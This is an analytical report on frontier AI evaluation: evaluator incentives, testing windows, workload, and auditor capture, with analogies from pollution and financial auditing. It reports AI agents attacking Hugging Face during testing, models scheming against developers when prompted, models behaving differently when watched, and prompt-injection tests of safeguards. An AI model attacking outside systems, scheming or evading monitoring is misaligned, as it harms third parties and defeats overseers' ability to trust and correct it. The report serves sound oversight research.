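Evaluators also have an incentive to look for dramatic results. A headline saying that a model can deceive its developers attracts almost as much attention if the model does so in 1% of trials as in 50%, so evaluators gain little from measuring how often it happens. Developers benefit too, because a frightening result suggests a powerful product. They can give more access to evaluators who produce such results, or feature the results in the documents they publish with a new model. Leicht warns that evaluations will lose support if they start to look like part of the developers' publicity.

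A commenter on Alfour's essay had the opposite worry, that telling non-specialists a model cannot yet cause some catastrophe may make them complacent. The commenter suggested that it might be more cooperative to share the information that makes people take AI seriously, but conceded that this was not a solid basis for decisions. Choosing results for their effect would also confirm the suspicion that Leicht describes, and an evaluator who did so would have little credibility with anyone who found out.

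People can interpret even careful results in opposite ways. Leicht calls this the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that looks like either animal. Suppose a test shows that a model schemes against its developers when the prompt pushes it to do so. People who were already worried see a model that can scheme, while sceptics see a model that did what it was prompted to do. Neither reading is complete, since users will also write such prompts. The two sides would struggle to agree on a threshold at which a company must hold the model back. Leicht suggests putting more weight on propensity evaluations and explaining how much real harm could follow from a model's help with, say, a cyberattack.

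The last risk is that people get used to ignoring evaluation results. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass a specific evaluation before release, and companies were releasing models alongside worrying findings with no visible consequence. He argues that evaluators should have been calling for a halt if the findings showed serious present danger, which he did not believe they did. But if the findings were only early signs of a trend, he argues, the alarm around them used up credibility that evaluators will need later. An opponent of regulation could point to o1, an OpenAI model that worried evaluators, and say that its release did no harm.

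As a remedy, Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits. A neutral body could make the recommendation if evaluators think doing so exceeds their role. The recommendation should also make clear whether the worry is about this model or future ones.

Evaluators have long wanted to tie results to action. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes described tests concrete enough for developers to agree in advance which result would trigger which safeguard. Each developer would then feel less pressure to race, because it could expect its rivals to keep to the same standard. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, describes how companies' safety policies now set such red lines. But companies write these policies themselves, and Leicht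 thinks voluntary commitments are often vague and rarely constraining.

None of Leicht's remedies involves closing an evaluator. Existing organisations could make recommendations and measure propensities now, and separating their funding from that of campaigners is mostly a job for donors. But he thinks wider use of evaluations could make things worse while nobody has to act on the results, which is a reason to be careful about growth. Delaying growth is also risky, since governments may make outside testing compulsory before there are enough qualified evaluators.

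### Duplicated work

Every evaluator that tests an unreleased model needs a contract, secure access and someone at the developer to answer questions. They all need these in the same few working days before release, when outsiders can test the model. Several may have built their own tests for the same danger. A merged evaluator would need only one contract and could stop maintaining overlapping tests.

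In February 2025 Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute announced an arrangement that would have saved some of this work without a merger. They would develop tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. The developer could test a model once and choose to share the results with safety institutes around the world. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale was the first outside evaluator with authority to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale said in its announcement that countries had set up such institutes partly to avoid "redundant work in each country", but it gave no estimate of how much work they were repeating.

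There is little sign that the sharing part of the plan was carried out. In May 2026, Scale AI wrote that it had developed evaluation methods with the institute, by then called CAISI, and had similar arrangements with South Korea, the UK and other governments. Its account does not name a developer that tested once and shared the result, or an institute that accepted such a result in place of its own test. The South Korean agreement, which Scale AI (2025) announced that October, covers joint research, attacks on models to find weaknesses, and common standards. Scale also wrote in May 2026 that the US government still had no standing, independent ability to evaluate new models. Scale has an interest in making this claim because it proposes that governments commission outside evaluators like itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported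 that CAISI was by then also signing new agreements to test developers' models before release.

The plan would have had limits even with more volunteers. The original announcement gave mathematics, reasoning and coding as examples of what the tests might cover. An institute worried about biological weapons would still need its own evaluation. It might also hesitate to rely on a company whose main business is supplying training data for AI. Two institutes can pool their work more directly, as the American and British institutes did when they published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

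How much duplication evaluators can avoid depends on the kind of test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish developing an evaluation from conducting it. One team can write a set of questions that works on any model and share it with the others. But getting the best performance out of a particular model often takes repeated adjustment, so each evaluator that wants to do this well needs its own time with the model. Sharing tests saves the work of writing them but does little to reduce competition for testing windows.

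Thurnherr and colleagues would also assign work to whoever is best placed to do it. Government institutes can handle classified information and are relatively independent, but their work is resource-intensive. Grant-funded outside organisations can experiment and repeat each other's tests, but their quality control is weaker. Thurnherr and colleagues see this repetition as an advantage, because a science of evaluation needs several independent teams to check a result. A merger that ended all repeated testing would remove those checks.

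The international network of government institutes is trying to make results from different evaluators comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, completed around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers the settings for running a model and the criteria for scoring its answers. If two evaluators use the same settings and criteria, a third may be able to build on their results instead of starting again. Alongside the guidance, the French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It also advised them to begin with a light test that shows whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Evaluators could apply the same advice before repeating a colleague's work.

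Secrecy limits how much evaluators can share. The Canadian institute recommends that they publish as much as possible but hold back sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons and methods for defeating safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers, and the questions could end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. As a result, evaluators may have to build the same test twice for some of the most dangerous subjects. Two small teams with private biology tests and similar access would have a good reason to merge, since their staff could then use one set of secret questions. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against exaggerating this problem, because much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance. For tests that evaluators can share safely, common methods would avoid most of the duplicated effort without a merger.

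### Bargaining with developers

Alfour's complaint about access could also support consolidation. Suppose a developer wants to say that an outsider tested its new model, and offers a short testing window and a strict confidentiality agreement. An evaluator that refuses loses access to the model, while the developer loses little if another will accept. Each evaluator therefore has a reason to accept terms that all of them dislike. If there were only one evaluator, or if all of them refused together, the developer would have to improve the offer or release the model without an outside test.

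The more evaluators there are, the harder a refusal is to sustain. If each of n evaluators independently has a probability q of accepting the bad offer, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 20%, that chance is 20% with one evaluator, 49% with three and 74% with six, which is roughly the number that a developer deals with before a release. The 20% is invented, and the formula treats evaluators as interchangeable. A developer that needs a biology test cannot replace SecureBio with a firm that tests coding, so specialists have more bargaining power than the formula implies. Still, having more evaluators protects the field when one drops out but also makes it easier for a developer to replace one that objects.

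Evaluators could also prevent this without merging, by agreeing to refuse work that falls short of minimum terms, such as those in AEF-1. Such an agreement fails if a competent evaluator stays out of it, and commercial evaluators would have to check that competition law allows them to refuse work jointly. Outsiders can undermine a merger too, by starting a new evaluator that accepts the terms the merged one turned down.

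Neither approach works on a developer that doesn't much want an outside test, because it would lose little if evaluators jointly refused. UK AISI has government backing and, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes its safety evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Yet Alfour includes it among the evaluators that depend on developers for access. A merged non-profit would be in a weaker position because it would lack that backing.

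Legal powers would deal with the problem more directly. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could accredit evaluators, broker their relationships with developers, and require developers to give certain evaluators access. A developer could still choose between evaluators, but it could not use that choice to avoid the minimum terms. Accreditation would also help reduce the risk that an evaluator hoping for repeat business produces favourable results.

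Putting everything into one large body creates a single point of failure, and the American institute's recent history shows how quickly such a body can change. It came out of a 2023 executive order by the Biden administration. The Trump administration renamed it and, according to Axios, changed it significantly. In 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost his post as its director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. The institute survived and was expanding its agreements with developers in May 2026. But if it had been the only evaluator, each change of leadership or priorities would have affected all outside testing in the country.

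People working in a single organisation would also tend to share blind spots. Alfour himself warns that evaluators who share a culture with developers will worry about the same failures and test for the same things. Merging METR, Apollo and Transluce would not bring in anyone from outside that culture, and it would leave fewer people able to notice what the merged organisation had missed. Developers would also need to win over only one set of managers.

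Thurnherr and colleagues draw on a comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries. Public bodies, or private auditors they appoint, tend to be more involved where the risk is high and the information sensitive, but too much public involvement can make auditing less efficient. This gives some support to having a strong public evaluator for subjects such as engineered pathogens, while private organisations continue to develop and repeat other tests. In the rest of the field, agreeing on common minimum terms would give evaluators much of the bargaining power of a merger and preserve second opinions. The case for merging becomes stronger if evaluators agree to such terms and then break them to win work.

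## How much testing the existing evaluators can do

Better terms are of limited use to evaluators with too few staff. One argument for creating more evaluators is that a few organisations cannot cover models that are large, have many uses and change every few weeks. The strength of this argument depends on how long evaluators get with each model, how many versions they need to test, how much of the work they can automate, and whether their tests are still hard enough for the newest models.

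### AEF-1 and the testing window

Evaluators who adopt AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, answer questions about the conditions of an evaluation and their conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it follows it by asking the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do for someone who got round them. The developer reads SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result because it looks bad.

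SecureBio also tells readers which versions it tested, for how long, and how any lack of access may have affected its judgement of the risk. These disclosures matter because a voluntary standard among evaluators does not require developers to give them more time.

SecureBio's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how large the shortfall can be. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five before the release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four.

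Other evaluators also have little time to test models. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, and he expected this to get worse. Evaluators may also need some of those days to agree a contract and set up secure access. MindStudio, a software company, wrote on its blog that Apollo Research had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but the figure is close to the one SecureBio disclosed.

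Evaluators have had short testing windows before. In 2025 METR tested two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in what it called "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that the models could do better if it tried harder to elicit their abilities. A hurried test can therefore make a model seem safer than it is.

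Evaluators may also do some of the work after the release date. The Frontier Model Forum divides developers' risk assessments into two stages, one for what a model can do and one for the measures that limit its misuse. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested the model's biological capability before release, but tested its safeguards after OpenAI had given it to a limited group of trusted organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse more than 90%. OpenAI could still have acted on this result before a wider release.

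Developers sometimes give outsiders longer. METR has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Each test lasted three weeks. One METR employee did the testing at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. They were testing the company's monitoring rather than a new model, so they did not have to finish in the few days before a launch.

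### An illustrative workload

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the case for more evaluators depends on time and on the number of model versions. Suppose developers release 12 frontier models a year, each model needs testing in six risk areas, such as biology and cyberattacks, and each area takes 80 person-days (one person working for 80 days, or 80 people working for one day). The total is 12 × 6 × 80 = 5,760 person-days, or about 26 person-years at 220 working days a year.

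On these assumptions, the 100 evaluation staff in the September 2025 dataset could test every new frontier model once, as could the few hundred people in Brundage and colleagues' wider estimate. Either group could also repeat each test independently, which would take about 52 person-years.

But evaluators rarely deal with a single, finished version of a model. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies that OpenAI had saved at different points in the model's development. It reported results mainly for the likely launch version and for a copy of that version without safeguards. Changes also continue after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on Astra, on 3 September. By the end of the month it had added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

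Users can make an unchanged model more capable by giving it new tools or finding better ways to prompt it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that such improvements after training make it hard to predict future risks from current evaluation results. Even thorough testing may not show what people can do with a model six months later.

In the next table, each model is assumed to have ten versions. The middle row shows the case where evaluators test one version in full and give each of the other nine a check that takes a tenth of the effort.

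| What evaluators test | Person-days a year | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| One version of each model | 5,760 | 26 |
| One version in full, nine with a light check | 10,944 | 50 |
| All ten versions in full | 57,600 | 262 |

Full tests of all ten versions would take up most or all of the existing workforce. Light checks would keep the total manageable, and they are realistic for some risks because an evaluator can rerun a fixed set of tests on each new version. For example, Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the same attacks on a later version would take much less work than finding them did. Light checks are less suitable when a new version might have an ability that the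 old tests weren't designed to measure.

The workforce figures also overstate how many people are free to test new models. Evaluators spend much of their time writing tests, doing research and reviewing developers' safety reports. METR's list of its work in 2026 includes two evaluations of models before release, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the two monitoring exercises. SecureBio is part of a group, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that won a contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. SecureBio's three-year share of the work includes building new tests and measuring how well human experts do on them.

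The figure of 80 person-days is also debatable. METR's exercise at Anthropic took about 15, if one person worked five days a week for three weeks. An uplift study, which has to recruit volunteers, could need far more than 80. Halving the figure to 40 would halve every total in the table, but testing all ten versions would still take about 131 person-years.

A short window creates a different problem, because more people have to work at once. Four people can do 80 person-days of work in 20 days, but finishing it in four days takes 20 people. Across the six risk areas, the number of people needed at once rises from 24 to 120.

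Those 120 people would test new models on only 48 working days a year, four for each of the 12 models. They would need other work for the rest of the year and would have to drop it whenever a developer had a model ready. Two launches in the same week would again double the number of people needed. Such an overlap is plausible, since on 22 September 2026 OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra report, and METR published a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

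Even 20 people may not manage in four days what four people can do in 20 days. Elicitation often goes in rounds, because each change to the prompts or tools depends on how the last one worked. If a round takes a day, a four-day window allows four rounds, however many people there are. Extra people can only try more approaches within each round. Longer access therefore improves the test as well as reducing the number of staff it needs.

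### Three people and a thousand transcripts

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows more directly what a small outside team can do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on its premises to investigate how the agents had behaved and reasoned. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

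The three investigators were due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and the three visits came to six days, or 18 person-days. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI supplied many more transcripts for the last visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators said that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly, so the same three people did better work because they had more time and data.

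They could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or about 37 person-years. Doubling the number of evaluators in the world would not make it practical to read the transcripts from an incident of this size by hand.

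The team therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents. It used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $22,000 for each person-day on site. OpenAI also raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without such help, a small evaluator with the same access to the transcripts might have been unable to analyse them.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was difficult to check. The investigators described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expected that others remained. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Extra human investigators would probably have helped most by checking more of the agents' work.

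Extra staff would not have widened the investigation, though. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

Automation has limits in ordinary testing as well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside testing partner, had left the test systems connected to the internet. Software can run far more tests than people can, but people still have to set up the environment correctly and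 notice when something goes wrong. AI auditing agents may take over more of this work as they improve, provided someone can establish how often they are wrong.

### Tests that models outgrow

Even an evaluator with enough staff and time needs tests that some of the newest models fail. METR measures how long a task models can complete using a suite of 228 tasks, only five of which would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. The suite was adequate when models failed at anything beyond an hour or two, but it has few tasks hard enough to compare models that can do a day's work.

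A small sample can give a misleading success rate. If a model has an even chance of completing each of the five long tasks and tries each one once, it has a 6/32 chance of completing at least four, and the same chance of completing at most one. So in 37.5% of cases, the evaluator would see a success rate of at least 80% or at most 20%, when the true rate is 50%. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck within a task, but they do not show whether the five tasks are typical of other long tasks.

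Another evaluator that ran the same five tasks would have the same problem. Someone has to write more tasks, and long ones take a lot of work to prepare. If an evaluator wanted 50 new 16-hour tasks, and three skilled people attempted each one to establish its difficulty, the attempts alone would take 2,400 hours, or 300 working days. More capable models need longer tasks, and if each of the 50 took a person a 40-hour week, the attempts would take 750 working days.

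Other tests are becoming less useful too. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had come close to the maximum score, according to its report on Astra. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of its tests of biological knowledge. Those tests can still show that one model knows more than another, but outscoring experts is no longer much of a warning sign once every leading model does it. SecureBio also uses practical tasks, such as designing proteins with specialised software, and has its own scientists question the model.

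Leaked questions can also spoil a test, so SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it does share. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them before. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores for its private tests, so that they cannot train a model on the questions it got wrong.

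Harder tests will not remove every doubt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings in which it was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluators have not yet worked out how to test the simplest AI systems well, and that each step up, from a model to a complete product to a group of interacting agents, adds sources of variation. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them, so they may behave differently in a test than they do elsewhere.

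Mallen still thought the findings could be valuable. He thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not cheating on tasks to pursue a goal that extends well beyond the task.

### Who tests which risk

The next table shows which outside organisations have tested or reviewed which risks at four developers. It draws on evaluators' reports, developers' publications and some second-hand accounts. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* is the source for two of the tests of that model: UK AISI's for actions outside the model's instructions and Apollo Research's for falsified data. *SecureBio*, a personal website's summary of Anthropic's testing, lists the organisations that helped to write biology tests for Claude Mythos Preview but does not make clear who ran them. METR's entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are for pilot risk assessments, which METR also carried out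 with Amazon.

 The table places METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 under autonomous work because that is METR's main subject.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | SecureBio (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra) | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science (helped write tests) | — | — |
| Cyberattacks | Irregular (named by OpenAI in 2025) | Irregular | — | — |
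| Autonomous work | METR (GPT-5.6 Sol) | METR (Claude Opus 5.5) | METR (pilot) | METR (pilot) |
| Deceptive or unauthorised behaviour | Apollo Research, UK AISI (GPT-6 Astra) | METR (review of Anthropic's own assessment) | — | — |
| Attacks on safeguards | Gray Swan (GPT-6 Astra) | Alice (by its own account) | Alice (by its own account) | — |
| Monitoring of the company's own agents | METR, Redwood Research | METR | — | — |

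Nine of the 12 cells for Google DeepMind and Meta are empty, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no empty cells. An empty cell means no outside tester is named in this evidence. Someone may still have done the work, since some developers do not name their testers and government institutes do not publish everything. But a customer or legislator could not use this evidence to find out who, if anyone, had independently checked Meta's models for help with biological weapons.

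The filled cells are less reassuring than they look. METR appears in seven of the 15, so if it lost staff or access, almost half of them would be affected. SecureBio appears in both filled cells for biology. The table also doesn't distinguish a three-week exercise from a test that may have lasted three days, and an entry for one model is weak evidence about testing of the next.

### Which shortages more organisations would relieve

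New organisations could help most by writing tests, since this work does not depend on a launch date and much of it needs no access to an unreleased model. Reuel pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. A university group could write long software tasks for METR or others to use.

A second team would be most useful where the table lists only one competent evaluator, as it does for biology at OpenAI. The empty cells are harder to fill, because METR's work with Google DeepMind and Meta suggests that both companies could already invite more outside evaluators if they wanted to.

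Existing evaluators can also grow. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount during 2025 and could therefore run more large projects at once. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Demand for evaluators' work will rise in 2028, when an Illinois law starts to require audits of the largest developers, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes.

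More organisations would do little to make up for a short testing window. Evaluators that specialise in different risks can work at the same time, which helps to cover the six areas in the example. But within one area, two teams of ten would have to divide the tests, agree on methods and each get help from the developer, all within four days. They could easily achieve less than one team of four with a month.

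Developers could relieve much of this pressure without delaying a launch by letting evaluators start on earlier checkpoints while the model is still being trained. If an evaluator did 60 of its 80 person-days of work on those checkpoints, five people could do the remaining 20 in four days once the final version arrived. The evaluator would still need to check whether the last stage of training had changed anything important, and might have to repeat some tests if it had. But most of the slow work, such as connecting the model to the right tools and learning how to get its best performance, would already be done.

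## Who pays and chooses the auditors, and what competition does to them

Even if evaluators had longer access, the developer would still decide who gets it and on what terms. Some people therefore think the number of evaluators matters less than who selects them, who pays them and what they may publish. If they are right, thirty evaluators competing for developers' approval could give the public worse information than three assigned by a government.

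Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in October 2026 that an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will lose business. Even if no one takes a bribe, the auditor may gradually come to serve the interests of the company it audits, which economists call auditor capture.

### How a lenient auditor wins business

A company that can pick the most lenient auditor can expect an easier audit as the number of auditors grows, even if every auditor is honest and none lowers its standards. Suppose each auditor's strictness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0, for an auditor that passes everything, and 1, for an auditor that passes nothing. With n auditors, the most lenient has an expected strictness of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 with one auditor, 0.25 with three and about 0.14 with six. If a public body picks the auditor at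 random instead, the expected strictness is 0.5 however many auditors there are.

Auditors may also lower their standards to keep a client. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw in a model. If it reports the flaw, its chance of losing the developer's future work, which is worth V, rises by s. If it plays the flaw down, there is a probability d that someone finds out, in which case the damage to its reputation costs it R. The evaluator has an incentive to play the flaw down when sV is greater than dR.

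Suppose V is $2 million, s is 30%, d is 5% and R is $5 million. Honesty then has an expected cost of $600,000, and concealment $250,000. If outside checks raised d to 20%, the expected cost of concealment would be $1 million and honesty would be cheaper. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how competition can discourage honesty. A rival evaluator gives the developer somewhere else to go, which raises s and therefore the expected cost of honesty.

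The calculation leaves out conscience, which is probably a strong motive among people who joined the field to prevent a catastrophe. The calculation also applies to a non-profit that takes no money from developers. In that case, V is the value of continued access to unreleased models, which the non-profit needs for much of its work.

Competition can also reward strict auditors. If customers and regulators know which auditors are strict, a company gains more by passing a strict audit than a lenient one. But customers and regulators need some way to tell strict auditors from lenient ones, such as a record of which auditors missed flaws that later caused harm, and that record is still short for frontier AI.

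### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator approved the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

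The researchers worked with the regulator for two years, and 473 plants took part. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a different system, in which a randomly chosen auditor visited each plant and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

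Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character.

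The trial combined random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements and the bonus, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. It is evidence for the combination, and a government that adopted only the central fund might get a much smaller effect.

The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence that either was dishonest. Repeat checks would work best for fixed sets of questions with recorded settings, and worst for open-ended searches for deceptive behaviour. Random assignment assumes that auditors are interchangeable, which is only partly true in a field of specialists.

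There is no evidence that AI evaluators misreport results on the scale that auditors in Gujarat did. SecureBio, for instance, published its unfavourable finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. But Gujarat is still relevant to AI, because compulsory audits by approved auditors were not enough to ensure accurate reporting there while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

### A third credit-rating agency

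The credit-rating industry offers more direct evidence about adding a competitor. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used its growth to study competition in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

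Fitch gained more business in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared these industries between 1995 and 2006 to see how the two older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch's share rose. The ratings became more generous, less closely matched the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less accurately, apparently because of the competition from Fitch.

Fitch's growth was not random, and it may have been fastest in industries that differed in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for lasting differences between industries. The claim that a third agency caused inflated ratings is therefore plausible but disputed.

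A study of a different entrant, Egan-Jones, suggests that it matters who pays. Investors, rather than borrowers, pay Egan-Jones for its ratings. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. Egan-Jones had no reason to please the borrowers, and investors could compare its ratings with those of Standard & Poor's.

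Frontier AI, like the credit-rating industry, has a few evaluators and powerful clients. Adding an evaluator that depends on developers' fees could therefore lower standards, while adding one paid by governments, insurers or philanthropists could raise them. But a lenient evaluator is much harder to catch in AI than in credit rating. Investors can eventually check a rating against defaults, whereas a model that passes a test for help with biological weapons may never cause an attack, even if the test was poor.

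### Two auditors in France

French law requires companies that publish group accounts, including most listed companies, to appoint two independent audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint opinion. In theory, a company that wants a lenient opinion has to persuade both firms.

In *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (2009), Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen looked for accounting adjustments that raised a company's reported profits by more than its business explained, which can be a sign of lenient auditing. These adjustments were smaller in companies where at least one of the two auditors belonged to the Big Four, the largest international accounting firms, than in companies where neither did, and smallest where both did.

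Every company in the comparison had two auditors, so it is better evidence about which auditors a company has than about how many. More careful companies may also prefer larger firms. Denmark is a better test because it dropped a similar requirement in 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied the change and found no clear loss of audit quality.

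Adding a second auditor changes less than one might expect, because the company still selects and pays both. Each firm may also rely on the other to do the difficult checking. An AI developer might hire a small safety specialist alongside a large professional firm that can afford to lose the client. This arrangement would work better if someone other than the developer chose at least one of the auditors, and if each could publish a separate opinion when they disagreed. It would also take up more of the developer's staff time, which is already scarce before a release.

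### METR's free access and Accenture's fee

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. It told CNBC that it was not paid for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Donors have made it easier to refuse company money. In August 2026, METR announced commitments about five times as large as its total contributions in 2024, which were $13.6 million.

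Developers still give METR free use of their models and, for the Hugging Face investigation, free computing. METR could use its donations to pay for publicly available models, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to share it. The need for that access is the greatest source of pressure on METR, and refusing fees doesn't reduce it.

METR also has personal ties to leading developers, where Barnes and other senior staff used to work. They may find it harder to accuse former colleagues of negligence. An evaluator can disclose such ties and keep people off assessments of their recent employers. If it only discloses them, readers have to guess how much a tie affected the result.

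Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its first embedded evaluators, who come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. They will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic cited urgency as its reason for paying directly, acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to use their own funds.

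Accenture is large enough to lose the fee without much harm, so it is less vulnerable than a start-up with two clients. But it has a wider commercial interest in Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Accenture's clients, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. An unfavourable report from Faculty could therefore damage a product that its colleagues at Accenture sell. Accenture is also a Claude customer, so it is a third-party evaluator only in a loose sense.

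American accounting law restricts a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Anthropic could apply the same idea by choosing evaluators that don't sell its products or hope to sell them, but this would rule out several of the large firms that have spare staff.

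Evaluators also help write the standards that others use to judge them. According to NPR, Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. He is also head of governance at Transluce, one of the assessors OpenAI has chosen. Few other people know enough to write such standards, so some overlap is hard to avoid. It would matter less if people with no stake in evaluation contracts also had to approve the standards.

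### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded evaluation lets outsiders examine more, but makes them more dependent on the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that embedding is needed because a test of the finished model comes too late to catch harm the model does inside the company during development. Such a test also reveals little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier, and calls for evaluators to have the same access as employees.

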